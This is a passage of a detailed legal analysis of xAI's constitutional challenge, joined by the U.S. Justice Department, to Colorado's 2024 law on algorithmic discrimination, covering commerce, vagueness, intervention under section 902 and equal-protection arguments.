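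Weiser could similarly say that the 2024 law covered only decisions made in Colorado. He would have less support in the text than Kansas did, because the Kansas law required a solicitation "in this state" and Colorado's had no such phrase about decisions. Both xAI's example and the lender's are hypothetical, but xAI's is better because everything at the clinic happens outside Colorado, whereas a Kansan who borrowed while in Missouri would probably still have received the money in a Kansas bank account.

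Challengers have won at least one major case of this kind since *Ross*. In June 2025, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and nearby states ruled against Minnesota's limits on price increases for generic drugs. The limits applied to drugs delivered to consumers in the state, but the court found that they controlled the prices out-of-state manufacturers charged out-of-state wholesalers, according to Manatt's *Appeals Court Enjoins Minnesota Generics Pricing Law* (2025). But a federal court in Illinois refused to block a similar state law that year, as the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* notes.

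The Minnesota decision helps xAI, but the court objected specifically to control of prices, and Colorado's AI law didn't set any. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* also describes a limited remedy, an order that stops Minnesota from applying its law to certain out-of-state manufacturers. A similar order would help xAI with the out-of-state clinic but not with the Denver broker.

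### Did the law burden interstate commerce too much?

Count IV relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower, which already had a packing plant just across the California border and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new one.

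The Tenth Circuit considers four factors: the local benefits, the burden on interstate commerce, whether the burden is clearly excessive in relation to the benefits, and whether the state could serve its interests equally well with less effect on interstate commerce.

xAI calls the benefits "highly speculative", again because the legislature made no findings about discrimination by AI. The experiments on hiring and lending are some evidence of a real risk. Missing findings also matter less here than under strict scrutiny, because *Pike* asks about a law's "putative" benefits, meaning the ones it is supposed to bring.

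xAI says the law would burden it by forcing it to alter Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it at great expense. That argument is difficult to make after *Ross*, in which four justices wrote that pork producers could change their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and that the Commerce Clause does not protect a company's preferred way of operating. Goldsmith and Volokh, in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argue that lower courts should treat the four justices' opinion as controlling because it is the narrowest ground for the result. Like the pork producers, xAI might have been able to treat one state separately, by using different instructions for Colorado business customers instead of changing Grok for everyone.

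Goldsmith and Volokh also point out that internet companies can now usually tell which state a user is in, so they can adapt to local law much as other businesses do. This helps Colorado less than it would help most states, because its law depended on where people live. Location software can show that a patient is in Utah, but not that her home is in Denver. (Her medical file would probably include her address.)

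xAI adds that none of the major AI developers is based in Colorado. That does not prove much. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on oil producers running gas stations in Maryland, although the state had no oil producers of its own and the burden therefore fell entirely on companies from elsewhere.

xAI argues that the burden is excessive, citing national security, America's lead in AI and the federal government's objections to a patchwork of state laws. It also quotes the Tenth Circuit, which said in a 1999 case about a New Mexico law on online material harmful to minors that the internet needs a "cohesive national scheme of regulation". But nine years later, in *Quik Payday*, the same court treated uniformity as just one part of the *Pike* test and was not persuaded that it justified exempting internet lending from state law. A court should still ask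 what would happen if many states passed similar laws. Conflicting rules about bias could be very costly, but in Count IV xAI does not identify any state whose rules conflict with Colorado's.

It is also hard to compare the cost of retraining a model with the value of preventing discrimination. The Cato Institute's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) quotes Justice Antonin Scalia's complaint that judges applying *Pike* must decide "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

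On the last factor, xAI again says Colorado could enforce its existing civil-rights laws, but those laws mostly do not bind developers. A more convincing alternative would be the same AI law limited to decisions made in Colorado. That limit would still protect residents in most cases and would affect other states less, but it would give xAI no more than it could win under Count III.

There seems to be no reliable count of how often *Pike* claims have succeeded since *Ross*, but the outlook for challengers is poor. The pork producers lost even though five justices thought they had plausibly alleged a substantial burden and six thought courts could weigh such burdens against a law's benefits. The Harvard Law Review's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) explains that Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed the burden was substantial but voted to uphold the law because she did not think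 a court could weigh that burden against California's moral aims.

The majority in *Ross* also urged "extreme caution" before judges strike down a state law on these grounds. The Congressional Research Service expects that future challengers will need to allege discrimination against out-of-state businesses before a court will do any balancing. xAI takes its wording of the *Pike* test from *Green Room LLC v. State of Wyoming* (2025), in which hemp sellers challenged new state limits on their products and the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their Commerce Clause claim before trial.

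### Could a company tell what the law required?

A law violates due process if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In a 2012 case that xAI cites, broadcasters won because the Federal Communications Commission had punished them for brief nudity and isolated swear words under a policy it announced only after the broadcasts.

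Judges usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law. They are stricter when a law affects speech, because people who do not know what the law forbids will say less than it allows. The disclosures the 2024 law requires are speech, so the stricter standard probably applies to them. Whether it applies to the duty of reasonable care depends on whether a court accepts xAI's argument that building Grok is expressive.

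xAI objects that the law did not define "reasonable care". But this is the ordinary standard in the law of accidents, which applies to drivers, shopkeepers and manufacturers. The 2024 law was in one respect clearer than accident law, since it presumed that a company had been careful if it had met its specific duties. xAI could reply that courts have had centuries to work out what a careful driver does, while AI researchers still disagree about how to measure bias. It asks at what point a developer would have rebalanced its model enough. That is a difficult question, but laws often leave such matters of degree to judges and juries without being too vague to enforce.

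The objection to "substantial factor" confuses breadth with vagueness. In Count V, xAI quotes only the "any use" part of the definition and complains that it covers virtually everything. If so, a broker who relies on Grok's summaries has clear notice that the law applies. The vagueness is in the other part, which required that the AI's contribution be capable of changing the outcome. A broker who read Grok's summary but then calculated the applicant's income himself could not be sure whether the law covered him.

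"Historical discrimination" is the vaguest of xAI's examples. xAI asks how far back one must go, and whether the term includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. The law had no definition that answered these questions. But the term appeared only in the diversity exception, so a developer that did not use the exception could comply with the law without knowing what the term meant. An employer who wanted to use AI to recruit from a particular group would have had much more reason to complain.

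A developer that received a "credible report" of discrimination from a deployer would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general. If a broker sent xAI 40 loan files in which Grok had understated the incomes of Latino applicants, the report would surely be credible. A message saying only that Grok "seems biased" would probably not qualify. Cases in between would require judgment, but so do other reporting duties. Colorado teachers, for example, must report child abuse when they have "reasonable cause to know or suspect" it.

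The attorney general could have clarified many of these terms by issuing rules. xAI considers this power part of the problem, because the same official would interpret the law and enforce it, perhaps against his political opponents. But many government agencies have both powers, and a company can contest an enforcement action in court. xAI's complaint about timing is more reasonable. The law allowed but did not require the attorney general to make rules, and Weiser had adopted none when xAI sued, less than three months before the law's duties were set to begin.

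## How did the Justice Department become a party, and what can it ask for?

The last of xAI's six claims, Count VI, is that the 2024 law denied people equal protection of the laws by allowing discrimination in the name of diversity. It takes up about six pages of a 75-page complaint, but without it, the Justice Department would have had no automatic right to join the case. A 1964 federal statute lets the United States join private lawsuits about equal protection. The department has no similar right to join suits claiming that a state law restricts speech, burdens interstate commerce or is too vague.

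### A power from the Civil Rights Act

The statute is section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, now in the U.S. Code as *Intervention by Attorney General; denial of equal protection* (2024). It applies when somebody has sued in federal court over a denial of equal protection because of race, color, religion, sex (added in 1972) or national origin. The attorney general may then join the case on behalf of the United States if they certify that it is "of general public importance".

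The Supreme Court remarked in 1976 that members of Congress had left little explanation of what they wanted from this section. The events before 1964 are more informative. In 1957, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for the power to seek court orders against conspiracies to violate civil rights. Opponents on a House committee called the idea "truly shocking", and the Senate removed it from the bill. Congress also refused a broader version that Representative Emanuel Celler proposed in 1959, according to the history in the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. City of Philadelphia* (1981). In 1964 Congress granted a narrower power. The attorney general could sue over segregated schools and public facilities after receiving a complaint, but in other equal-protection cases could act only after a private person had sued.

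In its early years the department used section 902 mainly against segregated education. The Ninth Circuit's *Spangler v. United States* (1969) describes several of these cases. In one, private plaintiffs had sued over elementary and secondary schools in Alabama. The department joined them and also challenged a state law on tuition grants, which the plaintiffs had not done. It also asked the court to desegregate the state's trade schools and colleges, and the court agreed.

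The Trump administration has used the same section against policies that it says favor minorities. In February 2026 a federal judge let the department join a suit accusing UCLA's medical school of considering applicants' race (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff-Intervenor's Motion to Intervene*, 2026). The day before, the Justice Department (2026) announced a similar move against the Los Angeles school district, which gives schools in mostly non-white areas extra money for smaller classes. The 1964 act's text covers discrimination because of race in general, so a white applicant's lawsuit qualifies as well as a Black applicant's, though these cases would probably have surprised many of the act's supporters.

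### One day in April

The department filed its motion on Friday, April 24, 2026, along with a certificate from Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general. Blanche signed the certificate that day, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Colorado's lawyers made their first appearance in the case the same day and did not oppose the motion.

Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion to intervene the same day, in a short order reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 24(a)(1), a judge must admit anyone who applies in time and has an unconditional right to intervene under a federal statute. Domenico noted that xAI had brought an equal-protection claim and that Blanche had certified the case's importance. He found the motion timely because the suit was only two weeks old and the first scheduling conference was nearly two months away.

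Colorado gave up very little by not objecting. The Ninth Circuit had called the right to intervene "absolute" in 1969, and contrasted it with two other sections of the 1964 act that let the judge decide whether to allow intervention. Neither Domenico nor the judge in the UCLA case examined whether the attorney general was right that the case was important. Domenico also did not consider whether the equal-protection claim was likely to succeed.

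Colorado might have objected that xAI, a company with no race or sex, claims the law pressed it to treat other people unequally, not that the state treated xAI itself worse because of either trait. That difference could matter when a court considers whether xAI can bring Count VI at all. For intervention, however, the statute requires only a lawsuit "seeking relief" from a denial of equal protection, and Domenico accepted that xAI had filed one.

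### The department's reasons

In the Justice Department's press release, two senior officials gave different reasons for the intervention. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the Civil Rights Division, said it is illegal to make AI companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Brett Shumate, who heads the Civil Division, spoke mostly about the AI race and removing barriers to innovation. He said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results or promote ideological bias" and threaten national and economic security. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, made a similar point about "truthful output" on X.

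The officials overstated what the law required. No provision required a developer to make its model produce false output. For the Denver mortgage broker, preventing discrimination would have made Grok's summaries more accurate. The press release also describes the diversity exception as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms, without mentioning that it covered only AI used solely to widen a pool of people. Dhillon's objection concerns equal protection, but Shumate's points about innovation are policy arguments. The law firm Proskauer noted that they repeat the concerns in Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

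Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) called the intervention the administration's first move in court to limit states' power to regulate AI. The department was using an old legal power against rules for private companies' software, whereas in the school cases it had mostly objected to how public bodies themselves treated people.

The department has also helped xAI in disputes unrelated to diversity. In June 2026 it asked to enter a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, accuses xAI of running gas turbines without a permit at a power plant in Mississippi. It sought to have the case dismissed, arguing that the data center the plant supplies is critical to the economy and the military. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) also reports that Elon Musk gave more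 to Trump's presidential campaign than any other donor. The donations and the department's help in Mississippi make it harder to believe that equal protection was its only reason for acting in Colorado. But the department has also challenged race-conscious programs in which Musk has no evident stake. The Justice Department says it moved in June to join a suit against Evanston, Illinois, over reparations payments to Black residents.

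### Why the department claims only equal protection

The department's complaint raises objections beyond its legal claim. Mekelburg (2026), in *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, reports the department's argument that the law distorts what AI models produce and endangers America's lead in AI. Bloomberg Government wrote that both xAI and the department say the law infringes developers' First Amendment rights, but only xAI has made that a legal claim. The department asks the court to rule for it under the Equal Protection Clause alone.

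The United States has no general power to sue a state or city for violating other people's constitutional rights. xAI brought its claims under 42 U.S.C. § 1983, a civil-rights statute for people and companies whose own rights are at stake. When the department sued Philadelphia over police brutality without a statute that authorized the suit, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal, reasoning that Congress had repeatedly refused to give the attorney general such a broad power. A federal court in Maryland had already reached a similar result in *United States v. Solomon*, the subject of a law review note, *Constitutional Law-Standing-U.S. Attorney General Has No Nonstatutory Standing to Sue* (1977).

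The department can sue a state on its own if a state law conflicts with federal law, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010. But Congress had passed no statute that displaced Colorado's rules on AI. Other statutes allow some suits over constitutional rights, though states may dispute how far those statutes reach. In a case about its 2013 ban on large-capacity gun magazines, Colorado argues that the statute the department relies on is too narrow, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Enforcing Colo. Magazine Ban Violates Civil Rights*.

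The department had already invoked free speech while making an equal-protection claim in Loudoun County, Virginia, where a school had suspended two Christian boys who complained about a transgender student in their locker room. When the department announced that it would join the boys' suit, it cited students' First Amendment rights, K-12 Dive reported. But in its motion, it relied on section 902 and claimed religious discrimination under the Equal Protection Clause (Justice Department, 2025).

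If xAI had left out Count VI, the department could still have filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the federal government's views without making it a party. The department filed one in August 2026 in xAI's lawsuit over Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). A statement of interest may persuade a judge, but it doesn't let the department seek its own injunction, demand evidence from the state or appeal if xAI loses, all of which the department can do as a party in Colorado.

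### Whom would a court order protect?

xAI and the department want different orders. xAI asks the court to declare the 2024 law unconstitutional, but it asks for an injunction only against enforcement "against xAI". With that order alone, Weiser could have enforced the law against xAI's competitors. He could also have enforced it against businesses that use Grok, such as the Denver broker. The department wants to block enforcement entirely, according to PPC Land.

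Section 902 seems to allow the broader request. Once the government joins a case, it is "entitled to the same relief as if it had instituted the action". The Ninth Circuit interpreted these words in a case about Pasadena, California, where Black students and parents had sued to desegregate three high schools. The department joined and asked for an order covering the whole district, including 28 elementary schools and five junior high schools. The trial judge struck out the additional schools, but the appeals court put them back, holding that the government is not limited to what the original plaintiffs ask for.

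Colorado could argue that Pasadena was different because, as the Ninth Circuit pointed out, the attorney general could have sued that district himself under the part of the 1964 act about schools. No such provision would have let him sue Colorado over its AI law, so Colorado could say it is odd to ask what he would have won "as if" he had. The department's reading is still better, because Congress did not limit section 902 to cases the government could have started, and the words "as if" fit a suit it could not have started at least as well as one it could. However, the Ninth Circuit's decision does not bind a judge in Denver.

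A newer obstacle is *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about nationwide orders against Trump's attempt to end automatic citizenship for some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that federal judges probably lack the power to issue "universal" injunctions, which protect everyone whether or not they have sued. It said an injunction should go no further than necessary to give complete relief to the plaintiffs who have a right to sue. xAI's modest request is consistent with *CASA*, but xAI is unlikely to win an order protecting the whole industry on its own.

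The decision is less of a problem for the department, even though the department argued against universal injunctions in *CASA*. If the wrong the United States complains of is a state law that makes businesses discriminate, protecting only xAI would leave most of that wrong in place. The Court in *CASA* was also interpreting judges' general powers under a 1789 statute, whereas section 902 covers what the government may obtain. Colorado could reply that "the same relief" does not mean unlimited relief, and that the department must still show what injury an order would repair. *CASA* did not settle how broad an injunction the federal government can get against a state.

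An order that protects everyone also doesn't have to block the whole law. A judge could remove only the diversity exception, just as the court in the robocall case removed only an exception to that law.

### Could the case go on without xAI?

The Pasadena dispute also produced the main precedent on this point. By the time it reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1976, the students who had sued had all graduated, and no court had certified the suit as a class action on behalf of younger students. The justices said the case would "clearly be moot" without the United States. They found the wording of section 902 "somewhat ambiguous", but held that the government could continue alone "so long as such participation serves the statutory purpose". (The government's presence did not guarantee success. The Court went on to rule that the trial judge had no authority to make the district rearrange its attendance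 zones every year to maintain a racial balance.)

A settlement between xAI and Colorado would therefore not necessarily end the lawsuit. The department could continue with its equal-protection claim, but xAI's claims about speech, interstate commerce and vagueness would end.

The result is less certain if a court decides that xAI never had the right to bring Count VI, because the Pasadena students had a valid interest when they sued and only lost it later. Colorado could argue that the department cannot rely on a claim that was defective from the start. The department could answer that the rest of xAI's suit was properly before the court, and that federal courts may hear civil cases brought by the United States in any event. But the department would still need a statute that lets it sue over equal protection, and section 902 applies only if somebody else has sued first.

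## Would the law have forced or authorized discrimination?

The Justice Department makes two claims under the Equal Protection Clause. In Count One, it argues that the 2024 law would have forced companies to discriminate, because they could avoid uneven results only by treating people differently according to race or sex. In Count Two, it argues that the diversity exception let companies discriminate for reasons Colorado approved of. xAI also challenges the exception in Count VI of its complaint. It raises forced discrimination mainly in its claim about interstate commerce, where it warns that developers may overcorrect.

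Count One is a much broader challenge than Count Two, because accepting it would cast doubt on rules that federal courts have applied to employers since 1971. A judge who accepted Count Two could delete one clause and leave the rest of the law alone.

### How a law against discrimination could compel it

The department argues that the law "effectively requires developers and deployers to expressly use demographic characteristics", in a passage quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Its reasoning has roughly five steps:

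1. The law held companies responsible when AI produced worse results for a protected group, even if nobody intended this.
2. A company could protect itself only by evening out the results.
3. Evening out the results means treating individuals differently because of race or sex.
4. A state may not make private companies do what the Constitution forbids the state to do itself.
5. Colorado had no justification strong enough to excuse this.

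Suppose a screening tool passes white applicants more often than Black applicants. The employer fears an investigation, so it has the tool lower white applicants' scores until the pass rates match. A white applicant who would have gotten an interview loses it because of his race. If a state agency had lowered his score, it would almost certainly have violated the Constitution. The Justice Department says Colorado cannot get the same result by making employers fear an investigation.

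Step 4 is the soundest part of the argument. In *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisville ordinance that barred Black people from moving into mostly white blocks, and so kept private owners from selling to them. Government pressure to discriminate can also be enough to make a rule unconstitutional. In the 1990s, the Federal Communications Commission compared the racial makeup of radio stations' staffs with that of the local workforce when it renewed their licenses. It set no quotas, but in 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the rules pushed stations to hire by race and were unconstitutional.

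Colorado's law made no such comparison between a company's results and the population. The department therefore depends heavily on steps 1 to 3.

### Disparate impact and the Constitution

*Griggs*, the power-company case, interpreted a statute. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court refused to read the same rule into the Constitution. Black applicants to the Washington police had failed a verbal test far more often than white applicants, but the Court held that the Equal Protection Clause forbids only intentional discrimination. It added that extending the disparate-impact rule to new fields "should await legislative prescription". Colorado can argue that its legislature provided that prescription by passing the AI law.

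Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, in 1991, after the Supreme Court had made such claims harder to win. Even so, Hart, a law professor at the University of Colorado, found in 2014 that disparate-impact claims "are very rarely successful".

The conflict with equal protection became prominent in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) reports that 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took promotion exams in 2003. On the lieutenant's exam, 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 white and one Hispanic, then sued the city for disparate treatment.

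In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters who sued New Haven. It held that an employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for that impact. A gap in pass rates was not enough, since New Haven could probably have defended the exams as relevant to the job. The Court decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open.

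Justice Antonin Scalia thought the Court was only postponing "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact rules are constitutional. In a separate opinion, Scalia (2009) wrote that these rules "place a racial thumb on the scales" because they make employers look at the racial results of their policies and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate, it surely may not order private employers to do so. He argued that even without quotas, an employer that designs its hiring to reach a racial target still discriminates on purpose, just at an earlier stage. Count One applies his argument to AI.

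The four dissenters saw no conflict. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact are "twin pillars" with the same aim, ending workplace discrimination. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Disparate Treatment and Equal Protection* (2009) quotes the passage with approval. *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2010), an article in a Harvard law journal, reads the majority opinion as signaling that a freestanding disparate-impact rule is incompatible with equal protection. The opinion was at most a signal, because the majority expressly declined to decide that question.

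Six years later, in *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, even when it is unintended. A Texas nonprofit had accused a state agency of steering tax credits for low-income housing toward Black neighborhoods and away from white suburbs. The ACLU's *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* notes that every federal appeals court to consider the question had already read the Act this way.

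But the Court added limits, partly to avoid the constitutional problem. According to The Habitat Group, a publisher for landlords, a claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot identify a policy that caused the disparity, and a defendant can win by showing a legitimate purpose. In the majority opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy also told courts to prefer race-neutral remedies and warned that racial targets or quotas could raise constitutional questions.

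The Court has since become stricter about race. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It held that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programs had no "logical end point", a phrase xAI quotes against Colorado. But the universities had considered individual applicants' race when deciding whom to admit, and the Court did not decide whether a government may require a company to replace a neutral test that unnecessarily excludes one group.

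### Did the law demand equal results?

The law's duty covered only *unlawful* disparate outcomes. The department omits that limit when it describes the law as requiring companies to prevent the "risk" of disparate outcomes. "Unlawful" is better read as carrying over the defenses in other anti-discrimination laws. On that reading, an employer whose tool rejected more women than men would not have had to even out the results if it could have defended the tool under Title VII.

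This answers the claim that every statistical gap was illegal, but it does not fully answer Scalia. He was writing about Title VII, which already had those defenses. He complained that the defenses are too demanding, and that an employer cannot escape liability by proving that "its motives were pure and its actions reasonable".

Colorado's law was milder than Title VII in that it required only reasonable care. A company that took such care would have complied even if an unlawful disparity resulted. Scalia suggested that the government might defend a disparate-impact law as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, but he doubted that Title VII fit this description because it has no defense for good faith. Colorado's law didn't fit the description perfectly either, since a careless company could violate it with no hidden motive. But Scalia's objection has much less force against Colorado's law,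 because reasonable conduct was enough to comply.

Marking down white applicants would also usually have violated the 2024 law. Its definition of discrimination covered unlawful treatment of any individual because of race, and federal law forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. Unlawful discrimination against white applicants would not have met an employer's duty to prevent unlawful discrimination. Title VII also overrides any state law that purports to "require or permit" an employment practice that Title VII forbids, which gives a judge another reason not to read the duty as calling for such discrimination.

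The department can still argue that the law would have given employers an incentive to discriminate. Facing a penalty of up to $20,000 per violation, an employer might equalize selection rates across groups rather than argue at length that its test was necessary. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices worried that badly designed disparate-impact rules would lead employers to adopt secret quotas. That concern is reasonable for any such law, and Colorado's loose drafting could have made the problem worse. But an employer that secretly marked down white applicants would have replaced one legal risk with another that was harder to defend against.

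### Does every repair sort people by race?

Step 3 relies on an ambiguity in the word "uses." A company uses race when it compares approval rates by group, and also when it gives a Black applicant extra points. Only giving extra points treats an applicant differently because of race. As in the earlier hiring example, an employer can discover that a tool wrongly rewards rowing, remove that feature and then score everyone by the same formula.

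Scalia would not have accepted this distinction so easily. The employer looked for the feature because it saw a racial gap, and might never have removed it otherwise. In a 1979 case he cites, the Supreme Court defined intentional discrimination as acting "because of" an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. On a strict reading of that definition, an employer that drops rowing because it hurts Black applicants is making a racial decision.

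That reading goes too far, because correcting a plain mistake would become suspect whenever someone found the mistake by looking at race. In *Ricci* itself, Kennedy wrote that employers may consider potential racial impact "during the test-design stage", as The New York Times reported. New Haven went wrong by discarding results after people had studied for the exam and earned their scores.

Developers would usually have been in a better legal position than New Haven. If xAI tested Grok on invented applicants and fixed a problem before selling the next version, nobody would yet have earned a score under the old one. A deployer that threw out an existing shortlist because of its racial makeup would look much more like New Haven. A company's efforts to meet the same duty of care could therefore be lawful or unlawful, depending on when and how it acted.

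Recent cases also favor neutral repairs, though not conclusively. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020 and reserved places for the top students at each middle school. The share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73 to 54 percent. Parents argued that the school board had intended this, but in 2023 the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states upheld the policy. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissenting, but it could still take a similar case and rule the other way.

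The department's argument is strongest where no neutral change would close a gap between groups. If a model's predictions were accurate and useful but still produced a gap, a company could close it only by sacrificing accuracy or treating groups differently. But the word "unlawful" and the duty of reasonable care mattered most in such cases, because an accurate and necessary tool would often have been lawful despite the gap. The department would have to show that the law usually pushed companies into racial adjustments, and it has no enforcement record to cite because the law never took effect.

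### What would happen to Title VII and the Fair Housing Act?

If the argument succeeded in its general form, it would be hard to limit to AI. An employer covered by Title VII also faces liability for unintended effects and has a reason to track its results by group, but it cannot defend itself by showing reasonable care. A landlord under the Fair Housing Act is in much the same position. *The War Between Disparate Impact and Equal Protection*, from the Cato Institute's annual review of Supreme Court cases, calls the compatibility of such laws with equal protection the "central, looming question" that *Ricci* left open.

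A ruling in Denver would not strike down either federal law. The judge could also try to distinguish them from Colorado's, perhaps because their legislative records are much fuller or because courts have spent decades defining their defenses. But those differences matter only if step 5 is in doubt, and they don't rebut the claim that such laws compel racial discrimination in the first place. A trial judge would probably hesitate to adopt a theory that the Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to adopt.

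xAI would have an awkward time embracing the theory as well. It wants Colorado to rely on existing laws such as the Fair Housing Act and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which it describes in Count VI as bans on *intentional* discrimination but elsewhere as bans on discriminatory outcomes. If Count One is right, some of xAI's less restrictive alternatives have the same constitutional defect as the law it wants to replace.

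The department's position fits a wider federal retreat from disparate-impact liability. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that set a policy of eliminating such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. It also directed the attorney general to determine whether state laws imposing such liability, which would include Colorado's, had constitutional flaws that justified federal action.

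Several agencies have since acted on the order:

- In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact.
- In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints from workers.
- In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on fair lending.
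- In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money from it.
- In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact rule under the Fair Housing Act.

These changes don't repeal any statute, so workers can still sue their employers under Title VII, and tenants can still sue landlords under the Fair Housing Act. But the changes could have indirectly narrowed Colorado's law. If "unlawful" in its definition of algorithmic discrimination refers to other laws, the definition covers less when the federal government withdraws a rule, unless a federal statute or Colorado law still forbids the same disparity.

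Smith (2026) argues in *Elon Musk and the US government fought an AI anti-discrimination law*, an opinion piece for *The Guardian*, that the case against Colorado does not hold up and that the lawsuit is part of a coordinated federal effort. The executive order supports her claim of coordination, but it does not show that the legal argument is wrong, since Scalia made that argument sixteen years before the order.

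### What did the diversity exception allow?

Under the exception, algorithmic discrimination did not include the offer, license or use of a high-risk system "for the sole purpose of" expanding "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The introduced version of the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) already contained nearly the same clause, so the exception was not a concession added later.

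xAI reads this as a safe harbor. It says Colorado gave it a choice between continuing to build Grok as a "truth-seeking" model, with all the duties and risks of the law, and building an AI to promote diversity, which would have escaped liability. Altering a model to "increase diversity" would, it says, have made it "effectively exempt".

The law's text does not support that. Grok writes emails, summarizes loan files and answers questions about protein folding. Making its answers more favorable to one group would not have made expanding a pool its "sole purpose". xAI quotes those words when it introduces the clause, but leaves out the pool when it describes the choice. It also refers to preferences "mandated by Colorado", although no company had to use the exception.

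A few cases show how narrow the clause was, and where it was unclear.

| Use of AI | Did the exception cover it? | Does other law allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing an engineering job ad on more websites that women read | Very likely | Usually |
| Adding points to Black applicants' scores | No, because this ranks people already in the pool | No |
| Giving 10 of 30 places in a job-training program to one racial group | Doubtful, because the program gets no bigger | Almost certainly not |
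| Offering loans on easier terms to one racial group to win new customers | Unclear | Only under a special federal exception, if at all |

The department's best textual argument rests on the words "customer" and "participant." Someone who joins an applicant pool gets a chance to compete, but a borrower who joins a bank's customer pool has already received a loan. Expanding a customer pool could therefore mean handing out the benefit itself. Colorado could answer that "expanding" means adding people rather than replacing one group with another. That answer is more persuasive for advertising than for anything scarce.

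Federal lending law similarly allows lenders to run special-purpose programs for groups that would otherwise be denied credit, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed restricting them sharply in November 2025. A broad ruling against Colorado's exception could threaten those programs too.

### Is it discrimination to widen a pool?

Courts have often treated outreach differently from selection. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), a white man who did not get a federal court job complained that the employer had made special efforts to attract women and minorities. The federal appeals court in St. Louis ruled against him because the recruiting only made him compete against a larger pool of qualified people, which it said is not a legal harm.

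A 2001 decision from the appeals court in Washington supports the opposite conclusion. After losing the radio-station case, the Federal Communications Commission wrote new rules focused on recruitment. One option required stations to report the race and sex of their applicants. The court found that this pressured stations to aim their recruiting at minorities, and it struck down the rules. Recruiting money is limited, so a station that advertises more in one place may advertise less in another, and some white applicants might never hear about the job.

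That case gives the department good support, but Colorado's exception put much less pressure on employers. It did not require them to do outreach or report applicants' race. An employer that ignored diversity and advertised only in its usual places faced no extra duties as a result.

The department takes a stricter view of outreach in its July 2025 guidance for organizations that receive federal money, where it warns that recruiting at particular places chosen mainly for their racial makeup may be unlawful. Under that view, an employer that used AI to pick historically Black colleges for recruiting visits might be discriminating even if it later judged every applicant by the same standards. Courts have generally not adopted so strict a view.

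The exception did not name a race or sex. "Diversity" could mean more male nurses, more veterans or more people over 50, and laws that classify people by age or veteran status do not normally face strict scrutiny. xAI treats it as a defect that the clause covered almost any protected trait in almost any field, but this breadth also makes the clause look less like an explicit racial preference. The phrase "redress historical discrimination" is harder to describe as neutral, because it favors groups that suffered discrimination in the past.

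### Is Colorado responsible for what companies choose to do?

The Equal Protection Clause restrains states, not private employers, so Colorado could argue that it only declined to regulate some private conduct. A state does not have to ban private discrimination, and in *Crawford v. Board of Education* (1982) the Supreme Court said that a state may repeal protections that go beyond what the Constitution requires.

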